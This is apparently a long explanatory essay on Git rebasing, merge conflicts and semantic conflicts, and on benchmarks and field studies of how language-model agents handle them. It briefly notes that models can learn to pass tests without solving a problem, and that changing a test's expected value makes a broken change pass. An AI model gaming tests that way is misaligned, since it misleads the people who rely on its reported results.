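# Can language models rebase a branch, and what would that show about general capability?

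## What is a rebase, and what does it demand of whoever performs it?

Git is a version-control system, a program that records the successive states of a project's files so that several people can work on them at once and return to earlier versions. Its two main ways of combining lines of work that have diverged are merging and rebasing. A developer who rebases takes a series of changes made on an older version of the project and replays them on a newer one. Git often does this automatically, but when both lines of work change the same code, someone has to decide what the combined program should do. A language model working at a command line can now make that decision.

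### Commits, branches and two ways of joining them

A commit is a snapshot of the project, stored with a message and a link to its parent, the snapshot before it. According to Git's glossary, Git stores states rather than changes, so "the change a commit makes" means the difference between its snapshot and its parent. A branch is a name that points to the newest commit in a line of commits. Teams usually keep one main branch and do new work on side branches.

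Suppose an online shop keeps its price calculations in a file named `prices.py`. A developer starts a branch, `invoices`, from commit E and makes commits A, B and C on it. Meanwhile, a colleague adds commit F to the main branch.

```
          A---B---C   invoices
         /
    D---E---F   main
```

A merge would join the two lines in one new commit with both C and F as parents. A rebase produces three new commits on top of F instead:

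```
              A'--B'--C'   invoices
             /
    D---E---F   main
```

A' makes roughly the same change as A, but it has a different parent and is a different commit. The name `invoices` now points to C', and the old A, B and C are no longer in the branch's history. *Pro Git*, the handbook on Git's website, notes that merging and rebasing produce the same final snapshot and differ only in the history. This holds as long as whoever resolves the conflicts does so the same way in both cases. Rebasing is attractive because it makes the history linear. In open-source projects, it also moves integration work from the maintainer to the contributor.

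In an interactive rebase, Git opens an editor with a list of the commits, one per line. The developer can reorder the lines, delete some, combine several commits into one, reword a message, or mark a commit so that Git stops there for editing.

### The three-way merge

Git combines two versions of a file by comparing lines of text, and it needs the original version to do this. *How git cherry-pick and revert use 3-way merge* (Evans, 2023) gives a small example. One version of a function is named `greet` and contains "julia"; the other is named `say_hello` and contains "aanya". These two versions alone don't show which lines to keep. The original is named `say_hello` and contains "julia", so one side changed the function's name, the other changed the person's name, and the merged file should have both changes.

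The original is the common ancestor. For each stretch of lines, write O for the ancestor's text and X and Y for the two sides:

- if Y = O, only X has changed, and Git takes X;
- if X = O, only Y has changed, and Git takes Y;
- if X = Y, both sides made the same change, and Git takes it;
- otherwise Git has a textual conflict. It writes both versions into the file between rows of marker symbols and leaves the choice to someone else.

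Git keeps all three versions available during a conflict, according to its documentation on merging, so whoever resolves the conflict can look up the ancestor instead of guessing what it contained.

A rebase uses the same procedure. Evans had assumed that copying a commit to another branch meant working out its changes as a patch and applying the patch. When she tried this by hand on a commit that conflicted, the patch simply failed, whereas Git's own command had produced a conflict she could resolve. Git's source code explained the difference: Git performs a three-way merge in which the copied commit's parent serves as the ancestor. A rebase does this once per commit. (An older, patch-based method survives as an option. According to Git's manual page for the rebase command, it has in real cases put changes in the wrong place without reporting any conflict, because the surrounding lines looked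 alike.)

For the shop's branch the three merges are these:

| Step | Ancestor | Current side ("ours") | Incoming side ("theirs") | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | F | A | A' |
| 2 | A | A' | B | B' |
| 3 | B | B' | C | C' |

A single rebase can therefore stop three times, where a merge would stop once. The result of step 1 also becomes one side of step 2. If B left `prices.py` as it was in A, only the A' side has changed since the ancestor, so Git takes the A' version without reporting a conflict, and neither step 2 nor step 3 checks whether that version is right.

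The labels in the table often confuse people. In an ordinary merge, a developer has their own branch checked out, and "ours" means their own work. A rebase begins by resetting the branch to the tip of main. After that, "ours" means main plus whatever Git has already replayed, and "theirs" means the developer's own commit. In the words of Git's manual, "the sides are swapped". A developer who tells Git to prefer "ours" in a conflict, hoping to protect their own work, will discard it instead.

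Even people who write tests about rebasing can mix up which branch is being rebased. *Three-way* is a one-question test for language models from GitKraken, a company that sells Git software. Its set-up commands rebase main onto `branch-a`, so main is the branch being rebased, but the question attributes `branch-a`'s text to the "branch being rebased". The mistake doesn't affect the expected answer, because the question also specifies which text the model should prefer.

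### A worked example

Here is the function in `prices.py` at the three commits that matter for step 1:

```python
# Commit E, the common ancestor
def total(items):
    return sum(i.price for i in items)

# Commit F, on main: a new name and a new argument
def order_total(items, tax_rate):
    return sum(i.price for i in items) * (1 + tax_rate)

# Commit A, on the branch: cancelled items no longer count
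def total(items):
    return sum(i.price for i in items if not i.cancelled)
```

F also updated the existing code that uses the function, such as the checkout page. Both sides have changed the line that does the sum, so Git stops with a textual conflict. A good resolution keeps what each author was after:

```python
def order_total(items, tax_rate):
    return sum(i.price for i in items if not i.cancelled) * (1 + tax_rate)
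```

A bad resolution keeps the branch's version in full, so the function is named `total` again and no longer includes the tax. Steps 2 and 3 then apply without conflict, and the branch's new tests pass because they also use the old name. But the checkout page breaks because it calls a function that no longer exists. A developer will probably discover this by running the project's whole test suite, but not by running only the branch's own tests.

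Keeping only main's version causes a different problem. Cancelled items count again, and commit A becomes empty, so Git drops it by default. The tests in commit C should expose this once they call the function by its new name.

Keeping both functions side by side is the resolution that worries a reviewer most. Nothing crashes and no test fails, so someone has to read the code to notice that the checkout page charges customers for cancelled items, with tax, while the invoices leave out both those items and the tax.

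Suppose step 1 went well. Commit B adds a new file, `invoice.py`, which imports `total` and calls it on an order's items. The file exists on one side only, so Git adds it and continues. But `total` no longer exists, so the program fails as soon as it loads the file. This is a semantic conflict, in which Git combines two edits without reporting a conflict, but together they break the program.

Such conflicts occur in Git's own development. Hamano, the project's maintainer, described two branches that were each sound on their own. One added an operation that every storage method for branch names had to support. The other added a new storage method, whose author could not have known about the operation. After Git merged the text of the two branches, the code still needed a fix. Hamano wanted to file that fix under the pair of branches because neither branch alone caused the problem.

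Repairing `invoice.py` takes two edits. Changing the name to `order_total` is routine, but supplying the tax rate is harder because B's author wrote the file before tax came into it. The best evidence for the right rate is how the checkout page obtains its own. Someone in a hurry would pass zero, and the file would load, but the shop would send out invoices without tax.

Commit C adds two tests. One checks that a cancelled item adds nothing to the total, and the other checks that an invoice shows the right amount. Git again reports no conflict. Both tests need the new name and the new argument, and the invoice test's expected amount needs rechecking because it also dates from before the tax. If the repair in step 2 passed zero, the test will pass with the old amount and the mistake will go unnoticed. Similarly, if A's change was lost in step 1, the total in the first test will be 15 instead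 of the expected 10, and changing the 10 to 15 will make the test pass without restoring A's change.

The rebase command has an option, `--exec`, that runs a chosen command after each replayed commit and stops if the command fails. With the test suite as that command, the rebase above would not stop at B', because no test loads `invoice.py` until C is replayed. It would stop at C', one commit too late. A check that loads every file would stop the rebase at B'. To put the repair into B', the developer can run a second, interactive rebase and mark that commit for editing.

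### What an agent works with

An agent is a language model run in a loop, issuing commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory, and limits its steps. In a terminal, the model produces a line of text such as `git rebase main`. The harness runs it as a command and adds the output to the text from which the model produces its next line. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the task is finished or reaches the harness's step limit.

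Some of Git's defaults suit a person at a keyboard better than this loop. Git opens an editor when an interactive rebase starts, and again when the user continues after a conflict, so that they can revise the commit message. A harness that passes single commands back and forth may hang then unless someone has configured a substitute for the editor. A limit on steps can also cut the agent off between step 1 and step 3, leaving the repository in the middle of a rebase.

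### What the job demands

Much of a rebase is mechanical. Git finds the common ancestor, lists the commits, skips those whose changes main already contains, and combines every edit that does not overlap with another. Its `rerere` feature can also record how someone resolved a conflict and reuse the resolution when the same conflict returns. Merge tools that parse code can resolve some other conflicts, such as when two developers add different imports at the same spot.

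The remaining work is mostly figuring out what two people meant. Git's three-way rule ignores intent and compares only the two end states with the ancestor, so if both branches make a change and one later withdraws it, the merged file still contains the change. *Semantic Rebase*, a blog post by a developer who is building a tool for managing agents' branches, sorts rebases into four levels by how much of this work they need. At the first, Git replays the commits unaided. At the second, a person resolves textual conflicts while the shape of the code stays the same. At the third, the person sets the old code aside, works out what the branch was for, and writes that again on the new architecture. At the fourth, it may be unclear whether the work still has a purpose, as when one worker has deleted a subsystem that another was improving. The scheme rests on one practitioner's experience, not on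 measurement, but it helps classify the problems in the shop's branch. The conflict in `prices.py` belongs to the second level, and the missing tax rate leans towards the third.

Whoever performs a rebase must also keep track of hidden state. The files on disk belong to a half-finished history, and the correct next command depends on why Git stopped. The developer amends the commit after a stop for editing, but runs `git rebase --continue` after resolving a conflict. The two situations look much the same. In *git rebase* (2023), Evans collected complaints from people, several of whom had confused the two and ended up with stray or mislabelled commits. Others had resolved the same conflict ten times because a series of small commits changed the same lines. Evans suggests combining the small commits before rebasing, so that the conflict comes up only once.

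Whoever performs a rebase also has to check the code where Git reported no conflict. In *Git rerere and non-conflicting changes during conflict resolution*, Peff, a Git developer, advised users to treat a merge with reused resolutions as a good starting point and to confirm it with the compiler or automated tests, since the new context may contain other places that need the same fix. The same advice applies to any rebase, but tests are limited by what their author knew when writing them, as in the example of the shop's invoices.

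A developer who knows how can undo a mistaken rebase. While the rebase is under way, `git rebase --abort` puts the branch back where it started. Afterwards, the developer can look in the reflog, a local record of where the branch has pointed, find the entry just before the rebase began, and reset the branch to it. Some of Evans's respondents didn't know this as beginners and lost a week of work that they could probably have recovered. Making a spare branch before starting gives the developer a simpler way to go back.

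Sharing a rebased branch is riskier. If colleagues have built on the old commits, they will have to sort out two versions of the same work once the rewritten commits are published, and *Pro Git* advises against rebasing such commits. Git's `--force-with-lease` option refuses to overwrite the shared branch if someone else has added to it since the user last fetched it, but *git rebase* points out that fetching immediately beforehand defeats this check.

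Part of the skill of rebasing is knowing when to ask. The repository may not show whether anyone else is using the branch, or which tax rate belongs on an invoice. A colleague could answer either question in a sentence, and a rebase based on a guess would look just as finished as a correct one.

Can a language model complete a rebase like the shop's correctly? How reliably does it do so, given that some wrong results pass every test? If it is reliable, what would that show about its competence at other kinds of work?

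## How well do language models handle rebases and merge conflicts in tests?

None of the tests covered here tries a frontier model of late 2026 on a long rebase with real conflicts. Each tests one part of the job, and most of the detailed results come from older models. *GitGoodBench* (Lindenbauer, Bogomolov and Zharov, 2025) tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, on merge conflicts and on tidying up commits. *Merge-Bench* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) gave models from mid-2025 one conflict at a time. *Git-Assistant* (Garrachón Ruiz, de la Rosa and Borrajo, 2026) tested whether a model could list the commands that carry out a request. Only GitKraken's *GitBench* includes newer models, and its Git problems are very small.

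| Test | What the model produces | What counts as correct | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge-Bench | The merged text for one conflict | The developer's code, apart from comments and spacing | Gemini 2.5 Pro and others from 2025 |
| GitGoodBench | Conflict resolutions, or a tidier series of commits | The developer's exact text, or a model judge's preference | GPT-4o |
| Git-Assistant | A list of Git commands | The same files and tags as a reference solution | GPT-4o, o4-mini |
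| GitBench, rebase items | A short text answer | Text similar to the expected answer | Models up to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 |

### Resolving a single conflict

Schesch and Ernst built their test from merges that developers had already made. They replayed each merge in Git, collected the conflicts, and took the developers' resolutions from the committed code. This gave them 7,938 conflicts from 1,439 public repositories in 11 programming languages, without manual labeling.

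The model sees the ancestor's text, the text of both sides, and up to 20 unchanged lines above and below. It doesn't see the rest of the project or the commit messages, and it can't run the program. The prompt asks it to think about what each side was trying to achieve and to return the conflict unresolved if the intent is unclear. To score an answer, Schesch and Ernst strip the comments and standardise the spacing, then check whether the model's code is the same as the developer's. These are their results for four commercial models across all the languages, with a last column worked out from the first two:

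| Model | Same code as the developer | Different code | Left unresolved | Matches among conflicts it tried to resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% | 42.1% | 5.3% | 56% |
| o3 Pro | 45.1% | 40.9% | 14.1% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.8% | 34.5% | 20.4% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 31.7% | 20.9% | 47.3% | 60% |

In Java, one of the easier languages, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 62.5%, and a much smaller model that Schesch and Ernst trained on merge conflicts came second. The models left more conflicts unresolved in C, which was harder.

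Most of the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 comes from how often they attempted a resolution. Grok 4 left almost half of the conflicts unresolved, but the ones it did resolve matched the developer's resolution slightly more often than the other models' did, possibly because it skipped the harder ones. Which behaviour is better depends on how much harm a wrong resolution would do.

A model's resolution can differ from the developer's and still be correct. In the shop's `prices.py`, a model that wrote `(1 + tax_rate) * sum(...)` instead of `sum(...) * (1 + tax_rate)` would get no credit, although the customer would pay the same. Nor would a model that chose a different variable name. Some of the developers may also have resolved their conflicts wrongly, so a better answer would get no credit either. When Schesch and Ernst required the text to match exactly, including comments and spacing,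 Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 52.6% to 47.1%. They considered running each project's tests instead, but wrong code can pass tests, and a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem.

Other parts of the design probably raise the scores. To save on computing, Schesch and Ernst removed every conflict in which the ancestor, either side or the developer's resolution was longer than 20 lines. They acknowledge that this may exclude some of the hardest cases. They also removed resolutions longer than the ancestor and both sides combined, because these probably contain new code, so rebases that require rewriting a change for a new architecture are probably missing. Contamination may also raise the scores. Git generates the conflicts during the merge, so they don't appear in the repositories, but the developers' resolutions do, and Schesch and Ernst think these are almost certainly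 in the commercial models' training data.

It is hard to say whether 52.6% overestimates or underestimates the share of such conflicts the model can resolve correctly. The figure doesn't measure how many merges would work afterwards, because a model could get full marks for the conflict in `prices.py` and leave the semantic conflict in `invoice.py` untouched.

### Resolving every conflict in a merge

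GitGoodBench counts a merge as solved only if the agent reproduces the developer's text in every conflict. Lindenbauer and colleagues, most of them at the software company JetBrains, took real merges from Python, Java and Kotlin projects with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub. They published a set of 900 problems and a smaller set of 120 for quick trials, and ran GPT-4o on the smaller set. Half of those 120 problems are merges, each with one to eight conflicts. The agent had tools for viewing conflicts, whole files and the differences between the two sides.

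GPT-4o solved 13.33% of the merges, or 8 of 60. Lindenbauer and colleagues had sorted them by difficulty:

| Conflicts in the merge | Merges | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 31 | 22.58% |
| Several in one file | 13 | 7.69% |
| Several across files | 16 | 0% |

The paper's text puts the solve rate for easy merges at about three times the rate for hard ones, but its table lists a 0% solve rate for hard merges. The ratio of three fits a comparison of the table's first two rows.

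Lindenbauer and colleagues attribute the decline to the need for consistent choices across the whole merge. That is plausible, since the shop's new function name has to be the same everywhere. But the scoring would produce a decline even without that need. If a model had an independent 50% chance of matching the developer on each conflict, it would match on all of them in 25% of merges with two conflicts and about 6% of merges with four. The tools also made the agent work through the conflicts in order and submit a patch only for the current one, so it couldn't revise an earlier answer that turned out not to fit.

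The difference between GPT-4o's 13.33% on GitGoodBench and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 52.6% on Merge-Bench doesn't measure progress between the two models, because GitGoodBench requires an exact match on a whole merge, while Merge-Bench gives credit for each short conflict and ignores differences in comments and spacing.

### Tidying a branch

The other half of GitGoodBench's smaller set consists of 60 series of up to six commits, in which successive commits changed the same file. Lindenbauer and colleagues took this pattern as a sign that someone could improve the history by reordering or combining commits. They used each series for two different tasks.

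The first task was an interactive rebase. Before the agent acted, the harness started the rebase and put the changes from every commit into the prompt. GPT-4o then used special tools to look at the commits and edit Git's list of them. In the second task, GPT-4o received the changes as one disorganised set and had to divide them into sensible commits.

The rebases contained no conflicts, and the agent couldn't change the contents of a commit. In effect, the agent tidied a branch without moving it onto newer code. That is a common reason to rebase, but the shop's rebase was difficult because it involved moving to newer code.

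There is no single correct way to organise a series of commits, so Lindenbauer and colleagues had a language model compare the agent's history with the original human one. The judge considered the commit messages, the size of the commits, whether their order was logical, and whether the changes in each one belonged together. Model judges sometimes favour whichever answer they see first, so the judge made each comparison twice, with the order swapped. A task counted as solved only if the judge preferred the agent's history both times.

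By this measure, GPT-4o solved 26.67% of the interactive rebases (16 of 60) and 23.33% of the second task (14 of 60). Its overall solve rate, including merges, was 21.11%.

GPT-4o's score of 26.67% means that the judge preferred the agent's history to the human one in both orders for 16 of 60 rebases. This is not the share of rebases that GPT-4o completed properly, because a history as good as the human one, but no better, might not count as solved. A judge that tossed a coin each time would prefer the agent's history in both orders about a quarter of the time, or for 15 of the 60 rebases. Lindenbauer and colleagues regard the similar rates on the two tasks as evidence that the judge was consistent, but coin tosses would have produced similar rates too. They warn that relying on one model as judge may introduce bias, and recommend using several.

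GitBench includes a much easier version of this problem. In GitKraken's *Related changes split across commits*, several commits to one file have messages beginning with "WIP", for work in progress. The prompt includes a hint that such commits should probably be combined, and the model has to name them. It can identify them from their messages, without looking at any code or running a rebase.

### Giving Git the right commands

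Lindenbauer and colleagues first gave GPT-4o a terminal in a sandbox. It made no meaningful progress and had particular trouble with Git's interactive commands. They describe these results as preliminary and give no figures. They then built their special tools, with which 88% of attempts finished without an error, although far fewer counted as solved.

Git-Assistant tests the commands themselves. Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues at the bank JPMorganChase built a practice repository in which some local branches were behind the shared copy or had diverged from it, and uncommitted changes prevented the user from switching to three of the branches. The researchers wrote 100 plain-English requests for this repository, many of them paraphrases of one another. They wrote another 100, generally harder, for randomly generated repositories.

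The experiment compared three set-ups. In the first, GPT-4o received the request and general instructions. In the second, it also received a description of the repository's current state. In the third, GPT-4o only translated the request into a goal, such as "this branch contains the changes from that one". An automated planner, which is a conventional program, then searched for a sequence of permitted steps from the current state to that goal, using a formal description of what each Git command requires and changes.

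| Set-up | Practice repository | Random repositories | Rebase requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 12% | 12% | 10% |
| With the repository's state | 19% | 16% | 15% |
| With the planner | 81% | 59% | 95% |

The last column covers the 20 requests in the practice repository that involved a rebase. GPT-4o got two right when given only the request and three when also given the repository's state. The planner set-up got 19 right.

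Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues found that most errors made without the planner, about nine in ten in the practice repository, came from trying to switch branches, or sometimes to pull in a colleague's work, while uncommitted changes were in the way. Git refuses to do this if it would overwrite the changes. The usual solution is to set them aside first with `git stash`, which the planner did because its description of Git included the rule. Without the planner, GPT-4o also invented command options, including one for `git rebase`. With the planner, the model sometimes misunderstood the request or produced goals that the planner couldn't solve.

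GPT-4o wrote its whole list of commands before the system ran any of them. An agent would see Git's refusal and could stash the changes before trying again, so the low scores in the first two rows probably understate what GPT-4o could do as an agent. The researchers repeated the experiment with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did better than GPT-4o without the planner and worse with it, although the planner still gave the best results.

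The 95% for rebases doesn't measure how well models resolve conflicts. To run the tests without human help, Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues had Git settle every conflict automatically in favour of the newest commit. In the shop's `prices.py`, this would have kept either the tax or the rule about cancelled items and discarded the other. The scoring also compares only the final files and tags, not how the commits are arranged. Since a merge and a rebase can produce the same files, an assistant that merged the branches when asked to rebase could still pass. Git-Assistant doesn't cover recovery from an operation that stopped halfway.

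### Results for newer models

GitBench has 204 problems in 17 categories, including 12 problems on rebasing. GitKraken sells AI features that resolve merge conflicts and automate rebases, and it explains in *Introducing GitBench* that it wanted help choosing models for such features. It therefore has a commercial interest, but it publishes the problems and the models' answers so that others can check them.

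In the rebase item described earlier, the two branches change a project's title to "v2" and "v3", and the prompt says that the higher version is more appropriate. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 answered correctly, as did much smaller models such as gpt-oss-20b. In GitKraken's *Single-line status message conflict*, one branch changes a status to "Resolved" and the other changes it to "Failed". The prompt states which branch has which value and tells the model to keep the current branch's. In both items, the prompt's writer has already made the decision a developer would have to make in a real rebase.

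The model can't use tools or look at the repository's files. GitKraken scores its answer by how closely the text matches the expected answer, using twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. A short answer can therefore score highly even when it is wrong. "Title: My Project v2" and "Title: My Project v3" are both 20 characters long and share the first 19, so the wrong one scores 2 × 19 / 40, or 95%. GitKraken typically sets the pass mark between 80% and 90%, and the documentation for its code gives a default of 50%. Unless this item has an unusually high pass mark, a model that chose the wrong version would pass.

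The GitKraken benchmark shows other signs of haste. Its developer writes that a language model produced most of the code. Its notes for people adding new items also reverse the two sides of a rebase conflict. They place changes from the branch being rebased onto, such as main, below the dividing line, whereas Git places them above it.

GitKraken publishes a separate page for each model at each effort setting, such as *Openai / gpt-5.6-sol*. The effort setting controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. The table shows how many rebase items several models from 2026 passed, along with GLM-4.7 Flash, a small, cheap model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For the "JSON" column, the models had to answer in a fixed data format with named fields.

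| Model and effort | Rebase items passed, plain text | Rebase items passed, JSON | All 204 items, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 96.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 92.2% |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 84.8% |
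| Claude Fable 5, medium | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, low | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 84.8% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash, high | 11 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 92.2% |

Each score comes from a single run. GitKraken has since made three runs the default and now reports which items a model passes every time, but it labels its older results unsuitable for judging reliability. A difference of one or two items out of 12 also means little. Claude Fable 5 passed more rebase items at low effort than at maximum, which is more likely due to chance than to any harm from thinking longer.

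In plain text, GLM-4.7 Flash did as well on the rebase items as GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. Its entire run of 204 items cost about eight cents, compared with almost five dollars for Claude Fable 5 at maximum effort. Its longest rebase prompt was 246 tokens, or a couple of hundred words at most. Problems this small can show that a model lacks basic knowledge of Git, but not which of two good models would handle a long branch better.

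GLM-4.7 Flash answered 11 rebase items correctly in plain text but only 2 when it had to answer in JSON, and its overall score fell from 92.2% to 34.3%. The questions were the same, so the drop probably has more to do with the format than with Git. GitKraken found that some models produced text that looked like JSON but wasn't valid, and it counts an unreadable answer as a failure. General field names such as "answer" also worked poorly, so the company switched to specific ones such as "commit_message".

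The effect doesn't always go the same way. At medium effort, Claude Fable 5 scored 82.4% in plain text and 91.2% in JSON. Most of the gain came from a few categories. In one of them, where the model has to identify the commit that introduced a bug, GitKraken recorded an increase from 25% to 83.3%. Answers in that category have to match the expected text exactly, so a correct answer would fail if it included an extra sentence of explanation. An agent that passes commands to a harness in a fixed format could fail in a similar way if it chose the right command but wrote it in a form the harness can't read.

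## What happens when agents do version-control work in real projects?

Agents now submit code to public projects in large numbers, and their changes often conflict with the main branch or with one another. Researchers have measured how often these conflicts occur, but know less about how well agents resolve them. The closest measurements come from backporting, in which a developer moves a fix to an older version of a program. The rest of the evidence is weaker and consists of a tool for the Linux kernel, whose developer has given no accuracy figure, and individual developers' accounts.

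### How often agents' changes conflict

A pull request is a proposal to merge a branch into a project, usually on a site such as GitHub, where others can review it first. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AGENTICFLICT*, started with 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents and kept the 142,652 that appeared unmerged. For 107,026 of these, they could still retrieve the commits and have Git attempt the merge. Git reported a textual conflict in 29,609 of them, or 27.67%.

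| Agent | Pull requests tested | Share with a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 16,954 | 15.24% |
| Cursor | 7,196 | 19.75% |
| Devin | 8,241 | 22.85% |
| Claude Code | 779 | 25.93% |
| OpenAI Codex | 73,856 | 31.85% |

Codex wrote 69% of the pull requests tested, so the overall conflict rate mostly reflects Codex. The other four agents have a combined rate of 18.4%. Developers may use Codex for larger changes or in busier projects, and the comparison doesn't adjust for either, so it doesn't show that Codex is worse at avoiding conflicts.

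Large pull requests conflicted much more often than small ones. Ogenrwot and Businge sorted the pull requests into ten groups by the number of lines added and deleted. In a group where the typical change was 2 lines, 9.9% conflicted. The rate was nearly 30% at 25 lines and levelled off at 32–33% between 46 and 185 lines. Half of the conflicting pull requests had conflicts in at most two files, but a few very large ones raised the average to about 11 separate conflicts each.

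Ogenrwot and Businge left out merged pull requests because Git keeps no record of conflicts resolved before a merge. This probably raises the conflict rate, because a merged pull request had no conflicts left at the end, whereas a forgotten one can keep accumulating them as the main branch changes. They also didn't compare agents' pull requests with ones written by people. They cite an earlier study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work, but that study counted merges that developers had completed, so its figure isn't comparable with their conflict rate. Another study they cite attributed only a little over 1% of rejected agent pull requests to merge conflicts, so many of the conflicting pull requests probably failed for some other reason.

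Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, tested agents' pull requests against each other instead of against the main branch. In their data, which run from December 2024 to July 2025, 79.4% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another agent-written one in the same repository. They took one overlapping pair from each of 747 repositories and had Git merge the two. Of the 716 pairs they could test:

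- 19.8% conflicted when both pull requests came from the same product, such as two from Codex (119 of 601);
- 41.7% conflicted when they came from different products (48 of 115).

Pairs from the same product made up 99.5% of all overlapping pairs, so the lower figure describes the usual case. But ten very active repositories accounted for 91.4% of the pairs, and Xu and colleagues took only one pair from each repository. Their rates therefore describe a typical repository and may be wrong for the ten where most of the overlap happens.

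The conflicts affected 1,646 files, most of them source code. In 57.6% of cases, the two pull requests had edited the same part of a file. In another 26.8%, one had changed a file that the other deleted, and in 15.1%, both had added a file with the same name but different contents. The last two kinds are harder to resolve by comparing lines, since someone has to decide whether the file should exist or which design to keep. Xu and colleagues attribute the conflicts to agents working without knowledge of each other. Alternatively, some developers may have given several agents the same task and meant to keep only the best result, so nobody would have needed to merge those pull requests.

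Both studies measure how often agents' work causes conflicts, but neither tests whether agents can resolve them. They count only textual conflicts, so a merge that left the shop's `invoice.py` calling a function that no longer exists would count as clean.

### Moving a fix to an older version

When developers fix a security hole, people who use older versions of the program need the fix too. Someone has to backport it, often with `git cherry-pick`, which copies a commit using the same three-way merge as one step of a rebase. A backport goes to older code instead of newer, and it usually involves one commit instead of a series. The problem is otherwise much the same, because the surrounding code is different and a function the fix relies on may have another name or not exist.

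*BackportBench* (Zhong, Huang and He, 2025) collects 202 backports from 12 Python, Java and JavaScript packages. The agent gets the original fix, the newer code it belongs to and the older code, and has to write a fix for the older code. A task counts as solved if the tests that the developers' own backport repaired pass and the tests that passed beforehand still pass.

Zhong and colleagues ran three models from 2025 in SWE-agent, an open-source harness. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70.8% of the tasks, Qwen3-Coder 66.3% and GPT-5 62.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 91.1% of the Python tasks but only 46.3% of the Java tasks and 43.5% of the JavaScript ones. Part of the gap may be because SWE-agent was originally for Python, and they used an extension of it for the other two languages. Difficulty finding the right place to edit may explain some of the rest. When they gave GPT-5 the original fix and the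 files to change, without an agent, its score on the Java tasks rose from 44.8% to 62.7%.

*Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five tools on C and C++ code. The best was PortGPT, an agent that uses GPT-4o. Its developers had reported a success rate of 89.2%, based on their own manual review. Yang and colleagues scored every tool in the same way, and PortGPT solved 80.5% of 600 cases from earlier datasets and about 66% of 634 cases from 2024 onwards.

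TSBPort, a conventional program with no language model, solved 75.8% of the earlier cases, close to PortGPT's result, but only about 22% of the newer ones. Its developers built it for the Linux kernel, and the newer cases come from 80 different repositories. PortGPT handled this change much better.

The agents' success also depended on how much the fix had to change. The PortGPT column below covers the 634 newer cases. The other two columns come from BackportBench, whose categories are slightly different.

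| What the fix needed | PortGPT with GPT-4o | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-agent with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 85.2% | 69.2% | 61.5% |
| A new location | 74.4% | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| New names or syntax | 49.4% | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| New logic or structure | 24.0% | 62.5% | 40.6% |

One case that PortGPT failed is an example of the last row. A change to Linux adds a setting to a data structure that several functions share. GrapheneOS, a phone operating system with its own copy of the Linux kernel, doesn't have that structure, so the setting has to pass through a chain of four functions as a separate argument. The shop's missing tax rate is a small version of this problem.

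PortGPT's 24.0% and Claude Sonnet 4's 62.5% can't be compared directly, because PortGPT used GPT-4o, an older model, and the two studies score answers differently. BackportBench runs tests, while Yang and colleagues compare the result with the developers' own backport. They accept code that is identical apart from comments and spacing, or code whose edits closely match the developers' in place and content if a review also finds the fix equivalent. As in Merge-Bench, a correct answer can fail this comparison, most likely when the structure has to change. On the other hand, Yang and colleagues told PortGPT which function to edit, which an agent wouldn't normally be told in a rebase.

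For 45 cases, Yang and colleagues also prepared tests and working attacks to check whether a fix closed the security hole. PortGPT solved 36 of the 45 when judged by comparison with the developers' code, and also 36 when judged by running the program. The comparison was therefore about right overall for this small group, but it wrongly passed one fix and wrongly failed another.

Claude Sonnet 4 failed 32 of the 104 BackportBench tasks in the table's top row, even though the original fix needed no changes and copying it with Git should usually have been enough. A developer would probably try `git cherry-pick` first and edit the code by hand only if that failed. A better harness might get an agent to do the same.

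These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. Contamination may have inflated the BackportBench scores, though, because the benchmark's fixes come from public records up to August 2024, and the models may have seen them in training.

### A merge tool for the Linux kernel

*LLMinus* (Levin, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to resolve merge conflicts in the Linux kernel. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, first proposed it in December 2025, after Linus Torvalds talked at a meeting about his work merging other maintainers' changes into the kernel. According to Levin's first announcement, Torvalds can merge C code "in his sleep" but finds Rust harder because he knows it less well.

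LLMinus works as follows:

1. It searches the kernel's Git history for conflicts that developers have already resolved.
2. It converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar conflicts.
3. When a new conflict comes up, it finds the closest past cases and puts them in the model's prompt. A model with tools can also investigate the two branches before it proposes a resolution.
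4. If Git reports no conflict but the merged code fails to build, LLMinus gives the model a prompt to find and repair the problem.

Levin added the last step in the second version to deal with semantic conflicts. In a compiled language such as C, a build will catch a call to a function that no longer exists, but it won't catch a mistaken tax rate of zero, because that is valid code.

Levin tested LLMinus on the branches that make up linux-next, a version of the kernel that combines maintainers' work early so that problems show up before the work reaches Torvalds. He grouped the branches by subject, let LLMinus learn from the resolutions already in linux-next, and then had it resolve conflicts as a script merged the branches into about 40 test branches. He wrote on 21 December 2025 that after LLMinus had learned from the existing resolutions, a model needed very little help to resolve variations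 of the same conflict.

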